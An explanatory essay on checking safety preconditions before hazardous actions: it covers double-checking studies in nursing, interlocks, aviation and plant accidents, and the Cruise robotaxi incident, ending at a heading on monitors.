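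The value of a third person depends on why the first two failed. THERP assumes that each person's performance depends only on the person immediately before, a simplification that Swain and Guttmann call "not entirely valid". Under this assumption, adding a third person reduces risk more than lowering dependence by one level when dependence is low or moderate, and less when it is high. But if all three people read the same wrong label, the third adds very little at any level of dependence above zero, and reducing dependence is much better.

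Making the performer ten times less likely to err reduces every figure in the "two people" column tenfold, whatever the level of dependence. This assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to spot, which is optimistic if training removes mainly the obvious ones. Even so, a plant has good reason to fix a confusing procedure before hiring another person to check the work.

The value of an extra check also depends on when it happens. Swain and Guttmann consider a backup generator that a technician tests every Monday and forgets to reconnect 1 time in 100. An inspector who checks immediately afterwards misses 1 in 10 of these errors, so the generator is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time. Another check at the start of the fifth day, with a miss rate of 5 per cent, reduces this only to about 0.06 per cent. Even a perfect check at that point would lower it little further, because the generator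 would already have been disconnected for 96 of the week's 168 hours.

A plant with an extra hour of staff time for pump B would usually reduce risk more by having the second person run a full-flow test than by sending a third person to read the same label.

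## What studies of double-checking have found

The dependence figures that nuclear analysts use are mostly expert judgement. Hospitals can provide measurements, because many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it, and researchers can observe the nurses and count the errors that remain after the check. The precondition they check is that the syringe holds the right drug, in the right dose, for the right patient.

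Researchers distinguish independent checks from primed ones, in which one nurse tells the second nurse part of the answer beforehand, for example by saying "five milligrams of morphine" while holding out the syringe.

### The evidence up to 2018

In 2020 Alain Koyama and four colleagues published a systematic review of hospital studies of double-checking. They found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three, from Finland, found 56 per cent lower odds of an error when two nurses had checked. Another, a simulation, found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses carried out the check. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so most of the results describe an unknown mixture of the two.

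The largest trial dates from 1992 and covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one checked and 2.12 when two did, so a second nurse prevented about one error in every 1,160 doses. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the trial's researchers questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically. They had counted errors from charts and incident reports, which miss many errors. For example, a chart doesn't show the error when a nurse draws up the wrong amount but writes down the right one.

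In a later trial of insulin injections, nurses reported their own errors anonymously in the double-check group, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group. People tend to under-report their own errors, so this difference would have made double-checking look more effective than it was.

### Double checks on children's wards

A team led by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University avoided these problems by directly observing 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital in 2016, as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer then compared each dose with the child's medical record, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

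Hospital policy required an independent check for most drugs and explained in detail how to do one. The two nurses could be in the same room, but they were not to tell each other anything about the drug. The observers counted a check as independent only if the nurses did every visible step separately, and as primed if one nurse gave the other a detail at even one step. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, stresses how rarely nurses met the standard. The full counts, published in 2021, were:

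| Hospital policy | Doses | Independent check | Primed check | Incomplete or no check | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 3,563 | 36 | 3,296 | 231 | 72 | 71 |
| Double check optional | 1,577 | 7 | 409 | 1,161 | 29 | 37 |

Double-checking made no detectable difference to errors where policy required it. After adjusting for the nurses, patients and circumstances, the researchers estimated that a double check lowered the odds of an error by 11 per cent, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Where nurses chose to double-check, the odds were 29 per cent lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone.

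The contrast may come from why nurses request optional checks. Those with less than two years' experience were more likely to request one, possibly because they were unsure about something, and a colleague has to think to answer a real question. But the checks were not randomly assigned, and nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in other ways.

The study included only 43 independent checks, too few to tell whether independent checking works. Its error count also included almost any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. If two nurses have learned the same shortcut for mixing a drug, neither will see it as an error, so some of the 72 errors per 100 doses were probably ones that no colleague on that ward would have caught.

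### Trials with planted errors

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses on a simulated patient, with two planted errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. The trial randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 pairs to give midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check.

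Most nurses in both groups missed the wrong dose, but 33 per cent of the double-checking pairs noticed it, against 9 per cent of the single-checking pairs. All the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong drug, against 54 per cent of the single-checking pairs. The trial was so small that the dose result is compatible with double-checking having no benefit. Its use of different drugs is another weakness, since nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the policy says. However, four of the single-checking pairs double-checked anyway, which would make the second check look less useful than it was. Within the double-checking group, nurses found both errors more often when they checked independently.

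A larger trial led by Westbrook, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), tested independent checks directly. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals had 640 opportunities to detect an error. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order. Nurses checking alone detected 66.3 per cent of the errors, while independent pairs detected 77.7 per cent but took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

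That is a real gain, but smaller than it would have been if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated. A single nurse missed 33.7 per cent, so pairs would then have missed about 11 per cent (0.337 × 0.337). The pairs actually missed 22.3 per cent, very close to what the nuclear handbook's formula for high dependence would predict. The match may be partly luck, because some nurses also made less effort when they had a partner, which the formula doesn't represent separately. Even so, the two nurses' failures were still related, although they had been told to check independently and were watched doing it.

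The benefit of an independent check depended heavily on experience. Among nurses with at least five years' clinical experience, detection rose from 63.2 per cent alone to 82.5 per cent with an independent check. Among newer nurses, detection was 73.0 per cent alone and 67.0 per cent with an independent check, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer nurses found 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, apparently because they expected someone to check after them.

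Westbrook writes in her 2026 article that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This must refer to each nurse's individual performance, since the trial's main result is that the two nurses in a pair together found more errors than a nurse working alone.

### How a check loses its value

Part of the loss comes from expectation, because a verifier who has heard the answer tends to see it. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Habit can produce the same effect even when nobody has stated the answer. Berman and Dismukes (2010), who recorded crew deviations on 60 airline flights, describe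 a first officer who left a cabin-pressure control in the wrong mode, perhaps because most aircraft in the fleet didn't need the extra step. The pilots then went through two checklists that covered that panel and missed the setting both times.

Some checks fail because nobody looks at the item that is wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the faulty step but missed the error. In the other 15, their check apparently did not include that step. Training nurses to look more carefully would help only with the first 14.

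Skipped items are common elsewhere too. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, the typical participant completed one of the double check's seven items. At a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked most steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time. An independent answer would be most useful for the calculation, which also takes the most work.

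Prompting checkers to verify a specific item can help them catch many more errors. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, published by the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, cites a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs meant for another patient. Nurses caught 15 per cent of these errors without a prompt to verify the patient's identity and 80 per cent with one. Both groups had a second nurse, so the improvement came from the prompt.

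Junior nurses who notice a senior colleague's error may also not correct it. Verifiers can also put pressure on the nurse they are checking. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, some nurses raised doubts about the drug, but the second nurse wrongly reassured them or hurried them along.

Finally, a nurse may sign without doing the check. Some hospital computer systems require both nurses to log in before they can record a dose, but this doesn't ensure that both check it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists the common obstacles as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. A nurse facing several of these can log in far more quickly than they can complete the check the policy requires.

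### Less effort on a shared task

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when other people share it. People can do this without being lazy or even aware of it. Looking hard for an error seems less worthwhile if a colleague will probably catch it.

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin studied shared checking with a simulated chemical plant. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave participants three tasks at once, one of which was to monitor and cross-check a highly reliable automated process. Some participants were solely responsible for this task and others shared it. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two later experiments of the same kind, in which people who shared the task made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone. The drop was large enough that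 pairs did no better than one person.

In the same experiments, paired participants who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs then did better than individuals. A supervisor who records only whether "the team" completed a check therefore loses some of the check's value.

A machine partner can have a similar effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* gives the number of volunteers as 44, and Gizmodo reported that those who followed the robot found fewer defects. The participants saw the robot's work but did not work alongside it, and they knew that researchers were watching. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help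 with tasks?*, one of the researchers says that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in longer shifts, when the work is routine and there is little feedback.

How hard people check seems to depend on how reliable their partner is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier experiments found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that a poor partner can make people try harder. This is a problem when a person is added to check a good machine, because the fewer errors the machine makes, the less reason the person has to look. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites theoretical work by Bastani and Cachon which similarly concludes that contracts become less able to sustain human vigilance as the AI improves.

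*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), however, describes an experiment in which people who imagined or experienced a moral failure in a team took more of the responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was a person, with average ratings of about 48 and 41. The experiment measured only how responsible people felt after a failure, not how carefully they checked beforehand.

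### Signs an auditor can look for

An auditor rarely sees the check itself and must rely on the evidence it leaves. The signs below follow from the ways checks fail, but each could also have an innocent explanation, so none is proof on its own.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two signatures seconds apart | The verifier signed without checking | Both people signed at the end of a proper check |
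| A verifier who never reports an error | The verifier isn't looking | There were few errors, or staff fixed them without recording them |
| Planted errors that go unreported | The check doesn't catch errors of that kind | The verifier corrected the error but didn't report it |
| One written calculation where there should be two | The verifier read the performer's answer | The verifier used a calculator and wrote nothing down |
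| Junior verifiers who never question senior staff | Deference | Junior staff rarely check senior colleagues' work |
| Errors found later, after two people have signed | Both people missed them | Someone changed the item after the check |

The number of checks a person signs in a given period is often better evidence of whether they were done fully than the time between the two signatures on each check. On the Sydney wards, a check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. If one nurse signs ten checks in 15 minutes, most of them can't have been full checks, even if the time between each pair of signatures looks normal. Two signatures seconds apart are more suspicious at a nuclear plant, where the verifier is supposed to come back later, than on a ward where the nurses stand together.

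A verifier's record of finding no errors becomes suspicious only after many checks. If performers leave a detectable error in 2 per cent of jobs and a competent verifier catches 60 per cent of those errors, the verifier should report about 1.2 errors per 100 checks. The chance of reporting none in 50 checks is about 55 per cent, so a clean record at that point gives an auditor no reason for suspicion. In 250 checks the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and the auditor has good reason to observe the verifier at work.

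Planting errors is a much faster way to measure the share that a verifier catches, because the auditor knows how many there were. A verifier who normally catches 70 per cent of errors has only about a 1 in 400 chance of missing five in a row. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and someone must be ready to stop the action before it causes harm, so tests with dangerous drugs are safer in simulations. Staff who know about the tests will probably look harder, which makes the measured rate too high. But the Berlin experiments suggest that individual feedback is one of the few things that restore lost effort, so regular testing may also improve the check.

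### Whether hospitals should drop routine double checks

Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring routine double checks and let nurses decide when they want a colleague's opinion. She estimates that the checks take about 300 nursing hours a day at one children's hospital. The 2021 paper estimated 133 hours, based on fewer doses. Nurses could use that time for other work, and patients may wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics while a nurse looks for a colleague. Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that removed mandatory checks for high-risk drugs. Researchers studied 4,417 children over 40 months and saw no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital.

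That result is reassuring about common errors but is weak evidence about rare disasters. If dropping the check caused one extra death in every 2,000 children, that would be about two deaths among 4,417, too few to distinguish from the normal variation in deaths in an intensive care unit.

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine studies outside medicine, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. In none of them did two people detect more errors than one. The studies were few and mostly of fair quality, so they are weak evidence for either abandoning two-person checks or requiring them across whole industries.

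The main reply is *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit. ISMP accepts that Koyama's review revealed a lack of good studies, but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. A study of primed checks doesn't test independent ones, and the 2026 trial has since shown that independent checks can find more errors. But ISMP doesn't defend checking everything, and it ranks checklists and double checks only fourth among seven ways of reducing errors.

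*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, found that units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks caused the sixfold difference. Units that think carefully about which drugs are dangerous may simply report more of their errors.

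The objection that checks were badly performed helps defenders of double-checking less than it seems to, because a hospital that requires a double check gets only the check its nurses have time to do. In Sydney, under a clear written policy, nurses checked independently about 1 per cent of the time. For most drugs, the evidence supports Westbrook's view. For a short list of drugs where an error could kill, it makes more sense to keep the second check, assign it to experienced nurses, prompt them for each item and tell them individually how they did. Controlled drugs such as opioids are a separate case, because a second signature also deters theft.

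The case for dropping the check is weaker in other industries. A valve stays where the operator left it, so a verifier who didn't see the work can check it an hour later. Nurses can't wait that long for a colleague with a fresh mind when a patient is in pain.

England's National Health Service is preparing a better test. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to make a careful single check the default in six clinical services across three hospital trusts. Newly qualified and temporary staff can still ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation, without repeating the whole check together. The study will compare each service before and after the change, mainly to find out whether the method is practical. It excludes cancer services, which have their own checking procedures. A randomised trial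 is due to follow. Halligan (2025) describes it as a cluster waitlist trial, in which groups of wards would adopt single checking at different times and those still waiting would serve as the comparison.

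## Using interlocks and automatic warnings to confirm a condition

People check less carefully when the task is habitual or the responsibility is shared, so engineers often have a machine check instead. An interlock blocks the action until the condition holds. An automatic warning alerts the person about to act but doesn't stop them, and either device can fail without anyone noticing.

### How an interlock works

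Suppose a plant wants to stop anyone from isolating pump A while pump B is unavailable. A simple interlock would work in four steps:

1. Sensor: one switch closes when pump B's discharge valve is fully open, and another closes when the pump has electrical power.
2. Logic: the two switches sit one after the other on a single circuit, so current flows only if both are closed.
3. Permission: the current operates a relay, an electrically controlled switch, which stands for the answer "pump B is available".
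4. Actuator: the relay withdraws a bolt from the handle that isolates pump A. Without current, the bolt stays in place.

If a wire breaks or the power supply fails, the current stops and nobody can isolate pump A, because the interlock treats a missing signal as "not safe". An engineer could instead have wired the circuit so that current flows and sets off an alarm when the valve is shut. That circuit would work just as well when new, but a broken wire would then look the same as an open valve.

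The safer wiring causes more false blocks, because every broken wire stops the job until someone repairs it. It also doesn't protect against every fault, since a switch that jams closed will keep allowing the job to proceed whatever the valve's position.

The sensor also has to measure the condition itself, not the command meant to produce it. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the electrical command holding the relief valve open ended. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. For the same reason, the switch for pump B should be on the valve rather than on the button that opens it.

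### Railway signalling

Railways have used interlocks since the nineteenth century. When a signaller requests a route across a junction, the interlocking equipment checks that no conflicting route is in use, then orders motors to move the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. Before the signal can change to "proceed", detectors on the rails must confirm that the points have moved as ordered and locked in position, and other equipment must confirm that the track ahead is clear.

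Railways commonly use track circuits to prove that a section of track is clear. A power source feeds a small current into the two rails at one end of the section, and the current holds up a relay at the other end. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails and divert the current. The relay drops, and the signal behind the train turns red. A cut cable or a dead battery also turns the signal red, as does a broken rail in most cases.

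The interlocking also keeps the condition true. Once the signal has cleared, nobody can move the points until the train has passed, or until the signaller has cancelled the route and any approaching train has had time to stop. An operator who checks pump B's valves in the morning doesn't prevent someone from moving them before the afternoon.

Track circuits can still give a false pass. Rust or crushed leaves sometimes insulate the wheels from the rails, so a train disappears from the signaller's display. Wiring errors can have a similar effect. At Clapham Junction in London in December 1988, a technician rewiring a signal left an old wire connected at one end. The loose end later touched its former terminal and fed current to a relay that should have had none. The signal failed to turn red behind a train, another train ran into it, and 35 people died. The interlock had depended on a person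 checking its wiring, and the public inquiry found that nobody had made the independent wire count that should have followed the work.

### NASA's rules for hazardous commands

The US space agency applies similar principles to software. NASA (2022) put the current edition of its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, into effect on 8 March 2022, and it runs until 8 March 2027. The agency's handbook page on one of them, NASA's *SWE-134*, lists twelve things that safety-critical or mission-critical software must do. Three of them concern preconditions most directly:

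- The software must perform prerequisite checks before it executes a safety-critical command.
- It must reject a command that arrives out of sequence if executing it in that order could cause a hazard.
- No single software event or action may start an identified hazard.

On a spacecraft that has to arm a thruster before firing it, the first rule would make the software block firing if the fuel pressure was outside its limits. The second would make it reject a "fire" command that arrived before "arm", even if the pressure was fine. The third would require more than one message to fire the thruster, because radio noise might turn a harmless message into "fire".

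NASA's handbook also gives examples of prerequisites for a command, such as the correct mode, the correct configuration and the availability of the components involved. If one is not met, the software should reject the command and alert the crew, the ground operators or the controlling program. Without an alert, an operator may assume that the command worked.

SWE-134 also requires the software to start and restart in a known safe state. This is the software version of treating a missing signal as "not safe", since a computer that has just restarted can't rely on information from before the restart.

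Operators sometimes need to override the software. The rule requires at least two independent actions to do so, such as pressing a button and then entering a code, but it doesn't require two people. It therefore protects well against accidental overrides but hardly at all against an operator who has decided that the software is wrong.

For crewed spacecraft, NASA also requires the design to tolerate an inadvertent operator action even when one system has already failed. This is demanding because the failed system may be the one that would have caught the operator's mistake.

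### A silent warning: Spanair flight 5022

That combination occurred in Madrid on 20 August 2008. A Spanair MD-82 took off without its flaps and slats extended, the wing panels that add lift at low speed. It stalled and crashed within seconds, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Spain's air accident commission, CIAIAC, describes the failures in detail in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011).

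The crew had set the flaps correctly earlier that afternoon, but returned to the stand because a temperature probe was overheating. On the second attempt they missed four chances to get the setting right:

- The first officer did not move the lever after engine start.
- He read out eight of the nine items on the "After Start" checklist. The ninth was flaps and slats, and the captain interrupted to have him ask for permission to taxi.
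- The crew skipped the take-off briefing, which included the flaps.
- In the final check the first officer called out "eleven", the intended flap angle, while the flaps were at zero.

A horn and a recorded voice should have sounded when the pilots pushed the throttles forward. The cockpit recorder picked up neither, and the investigators could not establish why.

One suspected cause was a relay called R2-5, which signaled to several systems whether the aircraft was on the ground. The take-off warning works only on the ground, to avoid false alarms in flight. Current through the relay's coil meant "ground", and a spring pulled the relay to "air" when the current stopped. A loss of power to the coil would therefore disable the warning, whereas a track circuit that loses power shows the track as occupied.

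This was probably because the same relay also controlled the probe's heater. The heater has to keep ice off the probe in flight, so its safer default is "air". The safer default for the warning is "ground", but one relay can't provide both defaults.

This design had already failed in June 2007, when another aircraft of the same family took off from Lanzarote without flaps. According to CIAIAC's *Report IN 022 2007*, a tripped circuit breaker had put the aircraft's systems in flight mode, so the warning did not sound. The aircraft rolled as far as about 60 degrees to each side before it gained enough speed to fly normally. The crew later said they had trouble finding the tripped breaker because the white band that should have revealed it had turned grey with use.

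The evidence from Madrid is less clear. The probe had overheated on the ground six times in three days, which pointed to the relay. But other equipment that depended on the relay's power supply had behaved as it should on the ground, so the coil probably had current. CIAIAC thinks the relay's heater contacts had probably fused together, but is unsure whether this also disabled the warning.

Mechanics pulled the circuit breaker for the probe's heater. The rules allowed this because nobody had forecast icing on the route, and the mechanics labelled the instrument and recorded the defect. They didn't know that the heater shared a relay with the take-off warning. In a later test on a similar aircraft, the warning stopped working when investigators cut power to the relay. The only abnormal sign in the cockpit was a high probe temperature.

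*Conclusiones Spanair Congreso* (2021), a set of congressional conclusions on the accident, calls the warning's failure to sound the determining factor, while CIAIAC puts the crew's errors first and lists that failure as a contributing factor. CIAIAC's order seems right, since the failure mattered only because the flaps were up. But a working warning would very probably have prevented the crash, and aircraft have this warning because crews sometimes forget the flaps.

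The case also shows a weakness of warnings in general, since silence can mean either that everything is fine or that the warning is broken. A dead circuit in an interlock like the one on pump A stops the job, so somebody notices. The investigators suggest that the silence at Madrid may have left the pilots convinced that the flaps were out, even after the aircraft began to stall.

Such warnings do catch errors. A search of a US database of voluntary safety reports found 51 cases involving take-off warnings, 27 of which were attempts to take off in the wrong configuration. These reports can't show how often the warning fails, because a crew may never learn that a silent warning should have sounded.

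### One sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

The machine at Madrid failed to give a warning, but in the two 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS acted when it should not have. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. In the Indonesian accident, the left sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. In the Ethiopian accident, the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one stayed near 15. In both cases, comparing the two readings would have shown that something was wrong, but MCAS did not compare them.

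NASA's handbook recommends that software reject inputs outside their normal range. This check might have caught the reading of 75 degrees, which is implausible for an airliner climbing normally. It would be much less useful against an error of 21 degrees, which can produce believable values. Comparing the readings with those from a second sensor would expose both errors.

The 737 MAX had an alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Because of a software mistake, it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display, and neither aircraft that crashed had that display. Boeing accepted a single sensor partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds. The pilots were in effect the independent check on the sensor, but before the first crash nobody had told them that MCAS existed.

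Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right, so switching MCAS off is sensible when the pilots can fly safely without it. MCAS also now activates only once for each high reading, which limits the harm if both sensors are wrong.

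### A bypassed interlock: Bayer CropScience

Even a working interlock provides no protection if people have switched it off. On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The explosion killed two workers and injured eight, according to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*.

Staff used the vessel to decompose waste containing the pesticide methomyl. If methomyl is too concentrated, it can react faster and faster until the vessel bursts. Staff were therefore supposed to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it before adding any waste, and an interlock blocked the waste until they had done this. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) named the deliberate override of this interlock as a principal cause of the accident.

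The operators had to bypass the interlock to start the process at all, because the vessel's heater was too weak to reach the required temperature. The CSB chairman testified to Congress that this practice was longstanding and that managers and engineers knew about it. That night, the operators had also not filled the vessel with solvent beforehand. They had been working shifts of 12 hours or more, up to seven days a week, and had received too little training on a new computer control system.

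The preliminary findings of CSB (2009) list two bypassed interlocks, one for minimum temperature and one for minimum circulation, and a feed valve in manual mode. An operator who bypasses an interlock because of a known problem also loses its protection against problems nobody has noticed. In this case, the known problem was a weak heater. It explained why the vessel was cold, so a low temperature no longer seemed alarming and the missing solvent was easier to overlook.

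The plant's monitor for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, was also out of service during the start-up, but emergency staff assumed it was working and said that none of the gas had escaped. As at Madrid, people took the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

The operators bypassed the interlock because it blocked a routine job on every start-up and the company had left them no other way to do it. A better heater would have removed the reason for the bypass. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) records a recommendation that the company's hazard analyses specifically examine the risk of people intentionally bypassing safeguards. This change is useful because a hazard analysis that counts an interlock as protection is wrong if staff switch it off every time.

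### Keeping an interlock trustworthy

An interlock may go years without having to act, so someone has to test it in the meantime. In a proof test, staff create or simulate the unsafe condition and confirm that the interlock blocks the action. For pump B, they could close the discharge valve and check that the bolt on pump A stays in place.

The interval between tests matters a great deal. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and staff test every T years, an interlock that develops a fault will have been dead for half an interval on average when the test finds it. The probability that it is dead at a random moment is therefore approximately

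λT/2.

With one hidden fault every 50 years (λ = 0.02) and a yearly test, the formula gives 0.01, or 1 in 100. Monthly tests reduce this to about 1 in 1,200. The formula assumes that each test finds any hidden fault and that staff repair it immediately.

A test can miss a fault that comes and goes. Spanair's crews tested the take-off warning only before the first flight of the day. In 1987, after a very similar crash in Detroit, the manufacturer had recommended testing it before every flight, and three of the five other European airlines that the investigators looked at did so. None of the six episodes of overheating in Madrid and elsewhere happened on the first flight of the day, so if the same fault also disabled the warning, the daily test would have missed it each time. In October 2008, Europe made the test compulsory before every flight, but this still can't catch a fault that develops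 during taxiing.

A proof test can also leave a valve shut, as the pump test at Three Mile Island probably did, so someone must confirm afterwards that pump B's valve is open again.

Adding sensors helps, but the benefit depends on how the logic combines them. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports an unsafe condition as safe 1 time in 100, and wrongly reports a safe condition as unsafe 2 times in 100. If their errors are independent, the rates are:

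| Rule for allowing the action | False passes per 10,000 unsafe conditions | False blocks per 10,000 safe conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor reports "safe" | 100 | 200 |
| Either of two sensors reports "safe" | 199 | 4 |
| Both of two sensors report "safe" | 1 | 396 |
| At least two of three sensors report "safe" | 3 | 12 |

Requiring two sensors to agree gives the fewest false passes, but it nearly doubles the false blocks, and frequent blocks tempt people to bypass the interlock. The third sensor is therefore often worth adding. A shared cause of failure, such as one power supply for all three sensors, would make the real number of false passes much higher.

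Some bypasses are legitimate, for instance while a technician replaces a faulty sensor. IEC 61511, the version of the general safety standard for process plants, expects companies to limit how long a bypass lasts and to provide other protection in the meantime. A sound procedure for the Bayer vessel might have looked like this:

- Someone outside the shift, with no production target to meet, approves the bypass after finding out why the interlock is blocking.
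- A second person confirms the solvent level and reads the temperature from a separate thermometer before any waste enters.
- The control room displays the bypass for as long as it lasts, including at the change of shift.
- The bypass expires after a set time, and someone verifies that the interlock works again.

The system should also record the time of every override, who made it and why. A single override is little evidence of a problem, but an interlock that staff override on nine start-ups out of ten has either the wrong limit or, as at Bayer, a fault in the equipment it protects. A manager can spot this pattern in the log in a few minutes, but the log is only useful if someone who can approve new equipment, such as a heater, reads it.

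A complete record can still fail to prompt the right check. Spanair's mechanics properly recorded the disconnected heater, but the entry was about the probe and did not prompt anyone to test the take-off warning.

### What machines and people do better

Machines are better than people at checks that are frequent, simple and measurable. A track circuit checks the line continuously, while nurses on the Sydney wards carried out a proper independent check about 1 per cent of the time. Machines can also act faster than people, and an interlock can block an action ordered by a senior manager, whereas an employee who refused the order could be risking their career.

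People are better than automatic warnings at catching problems that no designer anticipated. While the Spanair crew waited at the stand, a flight attendant travelling in the cockpit asked whether "the relay had been replaced". The first officer replied that it had been pulled, apparently thinking of the circuit breaker. Nobody knows which relay the attendant meant, but it was a better question than any on the checklist. In July 2009 another Spanair crew saw the same high probe temperature, remembered the accident and tested the take-off warning, which failed. They checked the flaps and flew anyway, which was questionable, but they had found the fault by connecting the temperature reading to the accident, which no instrument did for them.

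A person and a machine also make a more independent pair than two people do, because they fail for different reasons, such as haste or habit in a pilot and a worn contact in a relay. This supports using both for the most dangerous actions, with the machine blocking the action and a person checking what the sensors can't measure. But the independence is easily lost. Pilots who trust the warning may check the flaps less carefully, and a mechanic who wires an interlock wrongly may also be the one who tests it.

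People also need to know when an automatic warning has stopped working. After the Detroit crash, a working group at the US aviation regulator recommended a light to show that the take-off warning had no power. The MD-82 at Madrid gave its crew no sign that the warning was not working. Such a light would have shown a loss of power, though not a stuck contact, and would have given a crew who saw it a strong reason to check the flaps again.

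## Letting a robot or vehicle confirm its own preconditions

The interlock on pump A tests one fixed condition, using a switch that works regardless of what the operator believes. A driverless car or a repair robot meets situations that nobody listed beforehand, so its software has to estimate the state of its surroundings and choose an action based on that estimate. An error in the estimate can both prompt a dangerous action and make it look safe. Rereading the estimate before acting gives the same answer, so this kind of self-check comes close to what the nuclear handbook calls complete dependence.

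### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), which later hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes.

IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before that car hit her. The collision happened in the next lane, about one car length ahead, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The taxi's sensors detected the collision, but the taxi slowed only slightly, a fraction of a second before it hit her too. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident.

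The taxi then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the accident as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned between the wheels. Fortune (2024) reported that it dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her. She survived. According to Carrier Management (2024), the car continued instead of making an emergency stop because it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

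Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another collision. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and neither the taxi's software nor a person confirmed that. The taxi already had evidence that someone might be, because it had tracked a pedestrian, detected another car hitting her and then hit something itself. There was also a chance to check, because the taxi stopped before moving again, according to Luu's notes on the investigators' main report.

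A second program that reread the collision type would also have approved the manoeuvre. A sensor under the car, or a remote employee looking at the camera images before the car moved, might have provided separate evidence. The software would also have needed to distinguish between not detecting a person and knowing that no one was there, because a pedestrian who disappears from view next to a car may be somewhere the sensors can't see.

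Most of the public evidence comes from reports commissioned by Cruise. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that ran the wider investigation, had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report includes almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. Koopman (2024), who analyses the accident using the same material, notes that the published technical report is redacted. California's motor vehicle department also had difficulty with second-hand evidence. According to Cruise, the department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

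### A simple monitor over a complex controller

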